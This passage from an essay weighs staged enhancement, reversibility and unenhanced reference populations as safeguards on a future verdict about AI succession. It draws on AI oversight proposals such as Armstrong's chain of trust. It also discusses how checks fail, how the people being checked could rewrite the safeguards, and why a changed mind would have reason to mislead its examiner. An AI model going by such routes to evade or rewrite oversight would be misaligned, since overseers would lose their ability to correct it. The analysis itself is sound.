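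The waiting period at each stage depends on how slowly problems appear. Dopamine agonists can cause compulsive gambling that begins months or years into treatment, and a heritable change would need at least a generation of observation. Fifty stages of 20 years each would take 1,000 years, which is a tenth of a 10,000-year reflection but longer than the entire reflection some people propose. Uploads complicate this, because one that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through 20 years in about a week. Its values might drift in that time, and whoever was checking it would have only that week to notice.

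Those judges should not have undergone the change themselves, but they need to be close enough to the volunteers to follow their reasoning. People at the previous level meet both conditions, so they make the decision in the fourth step. This requires some people to hold back at every stage while others go ahead.

### Where the idea comes from

Most of the thinking behind this procedure was about AI. In *Chaining God*, Stuart Armstrong (2008) asked how humans could guide a mind far beyond their understanding. He proposed a chain of gradually lesser minds running from the most powerful AI down to people, with a check on trustworthiness at each link. The AI would work out where a moral system would lead, and humans would say whether they found the result acceptable. He thought this suited people because they often can't foresee the consequences of a decision but are good at judging them once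 they see them. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described the approach as reducing the hard problem of making AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

*AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, summarises his rules for when something goes wrong. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another is untrustworthy, the operators should collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its checks and then behaves badly. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is "probably doomed". If the chain reaches a level where checking makes further progress too slow, people may decide to accept that limit.

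Armstrong's chain would be slow, and he doubted that it would produce anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from present human values. He called the method political because the result would depend on decisions people made along the way. Both points also apply to human enhancement. A chain of people would also be harder to check. As LessWrong's *AGI Chaining* explains, each AI would improve only a copy of itself, so it could inspect the result. An upload could do the same, but anyone with an ordinary body would have to rely on other people to inspect them.

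In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano addressed the related problem of how to give an AI a goal when nobody knows what humanity should want. He proposed defining the goal as whatever an emulated human would decide on after a very long time in a safe simulated environment with enormous computing power. He said this was not an adequate solution to controlling AI, but that it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

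Christiano later put the small-steps idea more directly in a reply to Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wants a wiser civilisation to succeed the present one. He wrote that people who are busy preventing disasters or competing with each other are badly placed to work out what is good, but they might reasonably trust versions of themselves without those pressures to choose the next improvement. Because many people would approve of themselves after being changed, Christiano suggested moving in very small steps, with each version approving the next.

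### Why one alteration can upset the rest

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in 2009 that enhancing an evolved brain is likely to go wrong because each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are. A change that looks like a simple upgrade can therefore upset the balance between them.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the condition are extremely sociable and don't show the usual fear of strangers. Many speak fluently but can't solve simple problems about shapes. Yudkowsky draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who suggested that the back of the brain is smaller than usual in these children while the frontal regions are spared, so frontal signals about speech and other people dominate. Researchers have since linked the sociability to particular missing genes, so Deacon's account may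 be incomplete. If it is even partly right, enlarging the frontal cortex to make people smarter might also change whom they trust.

Yudkowsky also expected a brain's tolerance for changes to run out. The first few might work, but each would take the brain further from the conditions it evolved for, until one broke it. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, and people might not notice if their goals shifted only slightly each time. This supports taking small steps with long waits between them. It also means that ten safe stages are weaker evidence about the eleventh than they seem, because the first ten may have used up the brain's tolerance.

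Regulators could avoid some bad candidate enhancements by asking why evolution hasn't already made the change. *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), by the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, uses this question to identify promising enhancements. For example, some memory drugs raise levels of acetylcholine, a chemical the brain already makes. If more of it were better, the brain would probably make more. There may be a harmless explanation, such as that the change once required too much food. But if nobody can find one, the drug probably has a hidden drawback.

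It is also unclear what counts as a small change. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends adding or replacing small parts one at a time and keeping the mind's overall structure. But Yudkowsky thought a competent upgrade would also adjust the five things that depend on the altered part and the twenty things that depend on those. Making all 26 changes might therefore disturb a person less than making only the first. A limit on the number of changes per stage could forbid the safer option, so regulators need to measure each step by its effect on the person.

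### How small is small enough

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, offers one way to measure this. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Since real people might find the result surprising, he distinguished three distances between them and a conclusion:

- **Short distance:** they would readily agree if someone explained it.
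- **Medium distance:** they would need extended education and argument, after which it would seem obvious.
- **Long distance:** they would find it "blankly incomprehensible", as opposed to outrageous or annoying.

Yudkowsky meant this scale for an AI's predictions about people, but regulators could also use it to check each stage. A step would be small enough if nearly all of the volunteers' new conclusions were a short distance from the views of people at the previous level. Those people could study a few medium-distance conclusions before deciding. A single long-distance conclusion about something as important as succession would mean the step was too big, and the regulators should divide it into smaller ones.

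Carlsmith imagines a self far removed from his present one, with a brain the size of a galaxy. It recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors, but it can't explain the appeal except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith can at least see the point of a world of happy puppies, but the enhanced self tells him that choosing it instead would be a terrible mistake. He has no way to tell whether this self has discovered something precious or gone wrong. He has more trust in an imagined self that has unlimited time and can look anywhere but isn't much cleverer than he is.

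An advantage of the short-distance test is that it respects disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. People are bad at predicting each other's considered views, and too willing to interfere for someone's own good. Applied to a stage check, this rule would stop enhanced people from dismissing their judges as merely slow.

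But people's sense of distance can change. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would treat regret after a modification much as they now treat regret after learning a simple fact, and so count it as a short distance. A step that would have shocked the people who wrote the rules might seem small to a society at its fifteenth stage. The regulators could guard against this by setting test questions at the start and asking every later generation of judges the same questions.

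### What small errors add up to

Even a good check will sometimes miss a corrupting change, and the risk accumulates over many stages. Suppose each stage has a 2 per cent chance of letting one through, independently of the other stages. This could happen if one proposed change in ten were corrupting and the judges missed a fifth of those. The chance of at least one such error after *n* stages is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 33 per cent after 20 stages and 64 per cent after 50. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has run a stage.

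To keep the total risk over 50 stages down to 5 per cent, the judges could let through a corrupting change only about once in a thousand stages. Splitting stages into smaller ones lowers the total risk only if it cuts the error rate at each stage by a larger factor than it increases the number of stages. For example, if regulators split 20 stages with a 2 per cent risk each into 40 stages with a 1 per cent risk each, the total risk would still be about 33 per cent. A larger cut in the error rate is plausible when a stage is so big that the judges can't follow the volunteers, but much less plausible when they already can.

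The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. If every panel of judges shares a blind spot, the same kind of corruption could pass repeatedly. One error may also make the next more likely, because the people it affects will soon be judges themselves. But later panels might notice damage that earlier ones missed. If a separate review caught half of the errors before they spread, the risk over 50 stages would fall from 64 to 39 per cent.

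Values can also disappear without any single error. Suppose each stage preserves 95 per cent of the values that people held at the previous one. Each panel would see people very like its own members and have little reason to object. But after 30 stages, only about 21 per cent of the original values would remain (0.95³⁰). To keep 80 per cent, each stage could lose no more than about 0.75 per cent, and no existing test could measure a person's values that precisely.

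Christiano suggested using the same multiplication to score a process of reflection. A person would look at who they had become after a short period, such as an hour, and estimate how much of their value was lost in the change. The scores for all the periods would be multiplied together, so no number of good hours could make up for one in which somebody replaced the person with an impostor. For a year of hourly steps to lose only 1 per cent in total, the average hour could lose only about one part in 870,000. Christiano thought the direction promising but saw many problems with combining the scores this way.

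The calculation also treats every lost value as bad. Some of the missing 79 per cent might be prejudices that people were right to give up. To tell these from values they would have wanted to keep, somebody has to look at why people gave them up, and the answer may depend on which stage of enhancement that person belongs to.

### Judging against the previous stage or the starting point

Imagine a questionnaire that scores how much people mind the thought of humanity ending, from 0 to 100. Unenhanced people average 80, and each stage lowers the average by 2 points. If judges compare volunteers with the previous stage and object only to drops of more than 5 points, they will never object, and after 30 stages the average will be 20. If they compare volunteers with unenhanced people and allow a total drop of 15 points, they will stop the process at stage 8.

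Comparing each stage only with the previous one misses slow drift, but comparing it with the starting point would block moral learning, even at late stages. Yudkowsky describes Fred, a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI. Fred might need years of education before he could write a good AI's code, and by then he would have rejected many of his people's beliefs. The original Fred might not even recognise him. A judge who demanded agreement with the original Fred would fail the educated Fred even if his new beliefs were right.

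Yet the original Fred can still be a useful judge. Yudkowsky points out that Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to turn one into the other. People can often assess an outcome without following the reasoning that led to it, which was also the basis of Armstrong's chain. So people at the previous level could examine the volunteers' reasons, while unenhanced people could assess the kind of world the volunteers now wanted. A large total change would lead to a longer investigation instead of an automatic stop.

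The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests a similar arrangement for uploads. The person would leave an earlier version behind to examine each modification and undo it if necessary. A much older version could also advise an intermediate one that still had the power to change course. A further question is whether the older version should be able to veto a change or only advise on it.

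Unenhanced people can only give advice as good as the explanations they receive. People at stage 30 may be unable to explain their view to them directly, so they might explain it to stage 29, who would simplify it for stage 28, and so on. If each retelling kept 95 per cent of the meaning, the unenhanced judges would receive about a fifth of it, and could easily approve a plan that nobody had proposed. It would help if some people from the middle stages could talk with people at both ends, and if the judges could question several of them separately.

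### Corrupted judges and endless judges

Carlsmith has described two problems that any such scheme must face, in discussing the theory that you should value whatever an ideal version of you would value. Anyone who holds this theory has to specify which changes make a person more ideal. As with Ines, they can't settle this just by asking the person afterwards, because a corrupted mind may approve of its own corruption.

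In one of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She might call this brainwashing before she reads the novel, but afterward she'll think she learned a better way to live from it. Without an independent truth about values to appeal to, it is hard to say which opinion should count.

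Stage checks partly avoid this problem, because the judges haven't undergone the change they are judging. But this protection lasts for only one step. If a corrupting change gets through, the people it corrupted will judge the next one, and they may approve further changes of the same kind. For example, a drug that made people slightly more deferential would make the next judges slightly more willing to accept another such drug on an expert's word.

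Checking the judges leads to Carlsmith's other problem, which is that the checkers could also be mistaken and so seem to need checkers of their own. He imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies would endorse each step after thinking for just as long. But he can't see why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, or a thousand years rather than a billion.

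This is a serious problem for a theory on which the final answer defines what is valuable. Carlsmith says he isn't objecting to processes people might actually run with limited resources, or to finding one they would trust more than themselves. A practical process only has to beat the alternatives. One is a single large jump, which would bring all the same risks with no opportunity to stop halfway. Another is to let people enhance themselves however they like. Staging looks better than either, even with a 64 per cent chance of an error somewhere in 50 stages.

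It is less clear that enhancing people in stages is better than leaving them as they are. Leaving them unchanged would preserve all the weaknesses on Wei Dai's list, from status-seeking to bad philosophy, but these are at least familiar. Christiano made only a modest claim for small steps, expecting the simple version to lose its value quickly once people had dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems. He thought they would then face hard questions about which improvements were best, and that even the early steps that looked easy would involve value judgements.

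At a 2 per cent risk per stage, the first five stages carry a total risk of about 10 per cent. If those five brought most of the benefit, as they might if they cured depression or improved poor memories, people could stop there for a century or more. Even if a sixth stage passed its trial, its supporters would still need to show that it was likely to improve the deliberation more than it endangered it.

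### When the order of changes matters

Even if every check works, people can end up with different values depending on which enhancement they choose first. Suppose two groups are both offered treatments to improve empathy and reasoning. One group begins with empathy, comes to care deeply about AI systems, and then uses its improved reasoning to work out what people owe them. The other begins with reasoning, grows suspicious of decisions based on feeling, and refuses the empathy treatment. The first group ends up supporting succession and the second opposes it. Each step could pass its check because the group's judges would find nothing unreasonable in it.

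Ordinary learning has the same problem, and Carlsmith sees no guarantee that the paths would converge even if everyone eventually had full information. Christiano adds that people have conflicting desires, and that different ways of improving people could strengthen different desires. In a group, the early steps can also change who has power over the later ones.

Regulators could test whether the order of enhancements affects the verdict by giving several groups the same changes in different orders. Three changes have six possible orders, which is manageable, but ten have more than 3.6 million. If the groups tested agreed about succession, that would be some evidence that the order hadn't decided the answer, though they might all have made the same mistake. If they disagreed, people would have good reason to distrust any one group's verdict. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean unpredictability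 in what people would come to want. Where there is a lot of it, he would leave the options open and wait for people to decide. For a choice as permanent as succession, the deliberators would then have to postpone their verdict.

### Which routes staging closes

Enhanced people could determine the verdict on AI succession by becoming the majority, persuading everyone else, doing something irreversible or rewriting the safeguards. Staging helps most with persuasion, because each new argument can be checked by people who are only slightly less able than those making it and have a fair chance of finding any flaw. But the gap between the most enhanced people and unenhanced people still grows with every stage. By the thirtieth stage, unenhanced people would be relying on a long chain of other people's judgements.

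Enhancing in stages delays an enhanced majority but doesn't prevent one. Trials keep the numbers low at first, but once a change has passed, the procedure doesn't limit how many people can adopt it or how many copies an upload can produce. Staging does even less to prevent irreversible acts, because each check examines what has already happened to the volunteers. They might pass every test and then launch probes to other stars.

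Enhancing in stages could make the safeguards easier to rewrite. If judges always come from the previous level, people who have already accepted 19 changes will decide whether to allow the 20th, and they may also want to revise the rules. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* thinks some version of the person must be able to edit the checking procedure, or it will eventually become "a stupid broken formality". That is probably true, but it matters a great deal which version does the editing. Unless unenhanced people keep control of the rules, staging won't stop enhanced people from rewriting them.

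So staging alone closes none of the four routes, though it narrows the persuasion route and slows the growth of a majority. It also depends on being able to act when a check fails. Armstrong's remedy was to start over, which is simple enough for software. But people who fail at stage 12 would need a safe way back to stage 11, and they might not want to take it.

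## Making enhancement reversible

Reversing an enhancement could mean restoring any of four things: the person's body or brain, their values and beliefs, their social position, or the world as it was before they acted on it while enhanced. This division is a reconstruction, and it matters because doctors who call a treatment reversible usually mean only that the body or brain can be restored.

### What each kind of reversal restores

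Suppose Ines stops taking the drug that sharpened her memory and reasoning. After a few weeks her brain works as it used to. Her old attachment to particular people may return, although she still remembers concluding that AI should succeed humanity. By then she has joined a panel that approves enhancements, and her book on machine minds has persuaded 50,000 readers. Stopping the drug won't take her off the panel or change her readers' minds.

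The table applies the same division to four kinds of enhancement. The entries for uploads are speculative.

| Change | Body or brain | Values and beliefs | Social position | Effects of past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Mostly recovers, over hours to months | May return, but memories remain | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Implant | Mostly recovers once switched off, apart from scarring | May return, but memories remain | Unaffected | Unaffected |
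| Embryo edit | No earlier state exists | No earlier self exists | Unaffected | Unaffected, and children may carry the edit |
| Upload | A stored copy restores it exactly | A stored copy restores them, without later memories | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first column combines changes that are merely temporary with changes that someone can control, a distinction Pugh (2019) makes in *No going back?*. A cold goes away, but nobody chooses when. Pugh reserves "full-blooded" reversibility for changes that people can end, and to some extent restart, when they want to. Many drugs fall in between. According to Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, the half-lives of psychoactive drugs range from a few hours to several weeks. With a half-life of three weeks, about 3 per cent of the last dose would still be in the body after 15 weeks.

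Deep brain stimulation is the best-studied brain intervention that can be switched off. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest, which doctors can adjust or turn off from outside the body. Most of the effects depend on the current and fade within hours after it stops. Surgeons can also remove the electrodes, and *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose surgeons removed the electrodes and then implanted new ones.

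The brain doesn't return entirely to its earlier state after deep brain stimulation. Inserting the electrodes leaves scars. In *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation*, animals with electrodes in one region showed altered brain metabolism whether or not the researchers had switched on the current. Stimulating a different region left chemical traces that were still there a month after the stimulation ended.

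The length of treatment also seems to matter. Pugh discusses patients with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years and kept some of the benefit after it stopped. An earlier study found no such lasting effect after only six months of treatment. A lasting benefit is welcome in a patient, but if enhancement implants behaved the same way, their effects would become harder to reverse the longer people used them. Regulators would then face a difficult choice, because a 20-year trial might reveal slow value drift only after the brain had reorganised itself around the device.

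An embryo edit is the hardest enhancement to undo, because the edited person never had an unedited brain to return to, and changing the gene back in adulthood would produce someone new.

### A patient with two states of mind

Doctors using deep brain stimulation have already had to decide which version of a patient to ask. The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described one case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A man with advanced Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement. Three years after the operation, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help, and his doctors judged that he could no longer make competent decisions.

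Adjusting the stimulator settled the patient's mood and restored his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms came back so severely that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting in between both kept his mind clear and controlled those symptoms. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the gap between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the disease advanced.

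That left him two options. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and take care of himself reasonably well. After a thorough ethical review, the doctors relied on the answer he gave without stimulation, because they considered him competent only in that state. He chose the stimulation and the ward, so they arranged his legal commitment to the regional psychiatric hospital.

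Turning off the stimulator restored his judgement, but he still had his debts. The case also shows that a person who gets their earlier mind back may not want to keep it.

Walter Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, compares the man's choice to an advance directive, in which people set out how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide. But the man lost his competence immediately, whereas people with dementia lose it gradually, and his doctors could restore it at any time. Glannon therefore thinks they had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. He also considers whether mania had made the man a different person, which would make it unclear who benefited from the treatment. He thinks enough of the man's memory and character probably survived for him to feel the relief he had asked for. Other people would choose differently. Freud, for example,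 had a painful cancer of the mouth for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end because he wanted to think clearly.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer, in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, sees the case as a conflict between respecting a patient's competent choices and respecting their sense of being themselves. A reply, *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), argues that the two can't be separated so neatly, since being true to oneself is part of what makes a choice autonomous. If so, a test of competence alone isn't enough. Pugh finds the case more encouraging, because the man had lived in both states and could compare them, while people usually have to agree to a life-changing treatment without knowing what the change will feel like.

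The Dutch patient was competent in only one state, which gave his doctors an advantage that a regulator of enhancement would lack. Meier and D'Sa invent a harder case, in which a woman named Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer and can make competent decisions with her stimulator on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and she turns down a demanding operation that might remove the cancer, but when it is off she feels able to face the operation. Enhanced people would resemble Ruth more than the Dutch patient. If anything, a standard test of whether someone can understand, remember and weigh information would favour the enhanced version of a person, no matter how far that version's values had drifted.

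### How often stimulation changes people

The Dutch patient's mania was unusually severe, but other patients' moods have also risen with the current. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 22 patients whose mood rose when doctors first programmed their stimulators. A systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, lists mania, depression, psychosis and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric problems after the operation.

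Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes someone's personality. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had written a lot about this danger with very little evidence. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* repeats their finding that 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes. Gilbert's team judged that only eight of those 21 offered significant evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that ethicists should match their claims to the data, but doubted that the trials Gilbert wanted would settle whether stimulation directly causes the changes.

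Two recent studies point in opposite directions. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and someone close to them rated those characteristics then and again six and twelve months after surgery. Among the 49 patients who finished the study, the average ratings went up. Twenty-three reported a substantial increase in at least one characteristic, and four reported a substantial loss. The people close to them gave similar ratings.

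In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 stimulation patients and their close relatives how the patients' personalities had changed, typically over about four years. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives said the patient had become less emotionally stable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the opposite. The study also covered 15 patients who received their medicine through a pump, and ten of them said they had become less conscientious. So electrodes may not be the main cause, since Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and personality and can get worse over four years.

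Merner's study is the better evidence because it measured people beforehand instead of relying on their memories. But it would miss any change that patients hadn't thought to fear, and people preparing for brain surgery are unlikely to list a change in their view of whether machines matter.

Reversible treatments allow a cleaner test because researchers can compare the same person with the device on and off, a few hours or days apart. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, explain why this helps. Most studies find fewer impulse-control disorders after surgery than before, but doctors also tend to lower the dose of dopamine drugs after surgery, and those drugs can cause such disorders. Comparing people on and off stimulation avoids this problem. The results are mixed, so the lower doses may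 explain some of the improvement. A regulator could use the same method to check whether an enhancement affects values, and that might be a better reason to require an off switch than the hope that people will use it to go back.

### Uploads that return to a saved state

An upload could undo an enhancement more completely than any patient could. Its operators would save a snapshot of its entire state before the change, and running that snapshot would restore the earlier mind exactly. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what would happen if groups of uploads did this routinely.

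Shulman's superorganisms are groups of related uploads who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group would begin with one upload and use exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software to determine how far to trust it. The group would then make as many copies as it needed. Each copy would work for a limited time before the group deleted it and started a fresh one from the same saved state, so no copy would last long enough for its values to move far from the original's.

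Resetting uploads to a saved snapshot would be a powerful defence against value drift, but Shulman recognised that it could serve almost any cause. Billions of identical copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with one officer for every other resident if necessary. They could protect a liberal democratic constitution or keep a tyranny in place permanently. Resetting an upload also preserves any faults it had when the snapshot was taken.

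Resets also erase what the uploads have learned. For some jobs this is an advantage. Shulman imagines two hostile countries that send joint teams of uploads to inspect each other for banned weapons. Each country could let the inspectors in because regular resets would erase any military secrets they picked up. But an upload that was reset every week while deliberating about AI succession would keep forgetting the arguments it had heard. For jobs that need more learning, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the upload knows what it has to know. The new snapshot would also preserve any drift since the first, so testers would have to examine it just as carefully, and the procedure would then amount to a stage check.

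Resetting an upload may also end a person. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. On a view that stresses psychological similarity, replacing an upload with a copy from last night might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild party. The comparison is much less comforting if the upload has lived for 20 years since the copy was made, and perhaps married. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who proposed leaving an earlier self behind to undo changes admits that undoing a change might just mean terminating the changed version. The commenter wants that version to stay honest with its examiner, but the risk of termination would give it an obvious reason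 not to.

Pausing the changed upload and storing it would be gentler, since someone could run it again later. But the pause might last thousands of years, and whoever controlled the archive would decide whether it ever ended.

If only willing uploads take part, the volunteers for regular deletion would mostly be people who don't mind being replaced by something similar that carries on their projects. Such people might also be unusually relaxed about AI replacing humanity. Nobody has tested this, but if the two attitudes go together, a safeguard meant to prevent drift would select deliberators who already leaned towards succession.

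### Whether an enhanced person may refuse

Suppose the trial ends and Ines won't give up her drug. She is healthy and competent, and says that going back would feel like brain damage. Medical ethics largely supports her. Glannon thought that if the Dutch patient competently refused any future pause in his stimulation, his doctors would have to respect the refusal. Meier and D'Sa write that under the law in England and Wales, a patient's latest competent decision takes priority over earlier ones. Removing an implant against someone's will would mean forced brain surgery, and deleting an upload that wanted to continue might be killing.

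On the other hand, a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, whereas a deliberator's refusal affects everyone the verdict will bind. One compromise would be to reverse only Ines's social position. She could keep taking the drug, but she would leave the review panel and have no vote on succession until she stopped. This would avoid forcing treatment on her, but it would create a group of very able people with a grievance and no vote, who could still try to persuade everyone else. It would also be hard to enforce once the group was large.

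Regulators could allow some enhancements they would otherwise refuse if those enhancements expired on a fixed date unless someone renewed them. Shulman's limited-life copies are an extreme version of this. Alternatively, an enhancement could continue until the person asks to end it. That is enough for people who dislike what the enhancement has done to them, but it doesn't protect against a change that makes people glad to have it, whereas automatic expiry returns them to their earlier state by default. Such a change would do the most harm in decisions about who judges AI succession.

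Expiry achieves little if Ines can renew the drug while she is still taking it. She first has to stay off it long enough for its effects to fade. Even then, her first few weeks may mislead her. Glannon mentions reports of patients whose depression rebounded when their stimulators stopped, and someone in that condition would probably ask for the treatment back whether or not it had been good for them.

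Meier and D'Sa suggest asking stimulation patients both with the device on and with it off, and offer five ways to proceed if the answers conflict. Doctors could follow the answer from the patient's usual state, the latest answer or the earliest one. They could record the patient's reasons in each state and present them to the patient in the other. Or they could change the treatments on offer until the patient chose the same one in both states.

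Three of these work poorly for enhancement. After five years on the drug, Ines's usual state would be the enhanced one, so relying on her usual state would favor the drug. Her latest answer would depend on which interview the regulator scheduled last, and using her earliest would leave out everything she had learned since. Changing the offer looks better where it is possible. If Ines would accept, both on and off the drug, a version that helped her memory without loosening her attachments, nobody would have to choose between her two answers.

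Sharing the reasons is also promising, but Meier and D'Sa admit that the patient has no neutral state in which to compare those reasons. People also have trouble telling which of their thoughts come from the stimulation, because they work its effects into a story that makes sense to them.

Expiry would change the electorate only if everyone came off the enhancement at the same time, shortly before voting. Suppose instead that every user takes an enhancement for five years and then comes off it for three months, on dates spread evenly across the population. At any moment, about 95 per cent of users would still be enhanced, so expiry would hardly affect a vote. Taking everyone off at once might be tolerable for a drug that slightly improves memory, but it would be dangerous if enhanced people were running the hospitals and power stations.

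### What the restored person should remember

If Ines remembers after the reversal that she favoured succession when she was cleverer, the enhancement can still influence her vote. She may no longer be able to follow the argument, but she will be inclined to trust it, probably more than she would trust a stranger's. If she forgets the whole period, as an upload restored from an earlier snapshot would, she loses whatever she discovered along with the influence. She would also be the same person who wanted the enhancement, and might well ask for it again.

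This dilemma is less serious for conclusions that people can check for themselves, for example by following a proof or repeating an experiment. So a sensible rule would be to preserve the enhanced person's proofs, data and recorded reasons, and let the restored person work through them. If she comes to agree for reasons she understands, she has learned something by her own standards.

A verdict on AI succession would also depend on values, and the check is weaker for values because her enhanced self might persuade her with a bad argument. Uploads would make it possible to test for this. Ten copies from one snapshot could read the enhanced self's case for succession while ten more read an equally skilful case against it. If each group ended up believing whatever it had read, their views would have depended more on the writing than on the truth. If most of both groups reached the same view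 after exchanging papers, that view would deserve more weight. A drawback of the test is that all 20 copies would be people with a claim to go on living afterwards.

Some insights would still be lost. An enhanced Ines might understand something about machine minds that no unenhanced person could grasp, and the rule would require her to discard it. If this happened often, reversibility would slow moral progress as well as drift. The loss would be smaller if enhancements came in small steps.

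### Which routes reversal closes

Reversibility does most to stop enhanced people from becoming the majority. If every enhancement lapsed before the vote, the electorate would consist largely of people in their earlier condition, though with newer memories. Reversal on request would achieve much less, because people happy with their enhancements wouldn't ask for it. Neither kind of reversal can turn edited children into unedited ones, and reducing a large population of uploads to one copy of each person would mean ending or pausing billions of minds.

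Making enhancement reversible would do almost nothing to address persuasion. Ines's 50,000 readers never took the drug, so they have no enhancement to reverse. Reversing the enhancement of someone who launched a probe to another star also wouldn't bring the probe back, so permission for irreversible acts like this has to depend on something other than the promise that enhanced people can return to normal.

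Whether reversibility protects the safeguards themselves depends on who controls it. Enhanced people who wanted to stay enhanced would have a strong reason to abolish the expiry rule before their enhancements ended, and years to do it. The power to extend a deadline would therefore have to belong to unenhanced people.

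## Keeping an unenhanced population for comparison

Unenhanced people can control the deadlines on enhancement only while there are enough of them to do it. If enhancement stays popular for centuries, hardly anyone may remain unenhanced by accident. A reference population is a group that stays that way on purpose. It could do three jobs, in a division that is again a reconstruction:

- Its members could serve as a comparison group, which would help researchers find out what enhancement had changed in everyone else.
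- They could be a reserve from which humanity could start again if enhancement went badly wrong.
- They could act as judges who decide whether to accept what enhanced people have concluded, including any verdict on AI succession.

One unenhanced population would struggle to serve well as comparison group, reserve and judge. A good comparison group resembles enhanced people in everything except enhancement, so its members should live in the same cities and read the same news. But a reserve has to survive a disaster in those cities, so it must live elsewhere with its own farms, hospitals and factories. After three generations apart, any difference between its values and those of enhanced people might come from the separation rather than from enhancement. Judges need to know enhanced people's arguments in detail, but a reserve may be safer if it never hears them.

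### What a comparison can show

Suppose 55 per cent of enhanced people favour succession, compared with 30 per cent of the reference population. This gap would show that the groups disagreed, but not which of them was right. Ines would be counted among the enhanced supporters whether she had changed her mind through moral learning or value drift, so researchers would still have to examine her reasons.

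If enhanced and unenhanced people disagreed about succession, that wouldn't prove enhancement was the cause, because unenhanced communities also drift apart. Suppose support for succession ranged from 20 to 50 per cent across ten separate reference populations. Support of 55 per cent among enhanced people would then be only slightly unusual. If all ten fell between 28 and 32 per cent, it would be striking. A single reference population can't show how much unenhanced communities vary, so several small ones are better for comparison than one large one.

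kh, the LessWrong author who proposed a reserve free of advanced AI, expects people to diverge a great deal even from the same starting point. In a note posted alongside *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, kh imagines one person's reflection running several times, each time in isolation. After long enough, kh thinks, the resulting selves would find one another silly. If that is right, a reference population's contempt for what enhanced people have become is weak evidence that they have gone wrong.

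The people in the two groups would also differ before anyone took anything. Suppose half of those eager for enhancement already favour succession, compared with 30 per cent of those who refuse it. A drug with no effect on values would then appear to have raised support by 20 points. Researchers could question everyone beforehand and compare how far each group moved, but the eager group might have been moving towards succession anyway. A lottery would be more reliable. Researchers would recruit only people who wanted the enhancement and make a randomly chosen half go without. But everyone who lost the lottery would still want the enhancement.

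METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble getting developers to work without AI when it tried to measure how much AI speeds them up (METR 2026). It paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More developers than in an earlier study refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks that ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks the study probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and so underestimated the benefit.

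### How the vaccine trials lost their placebo groups

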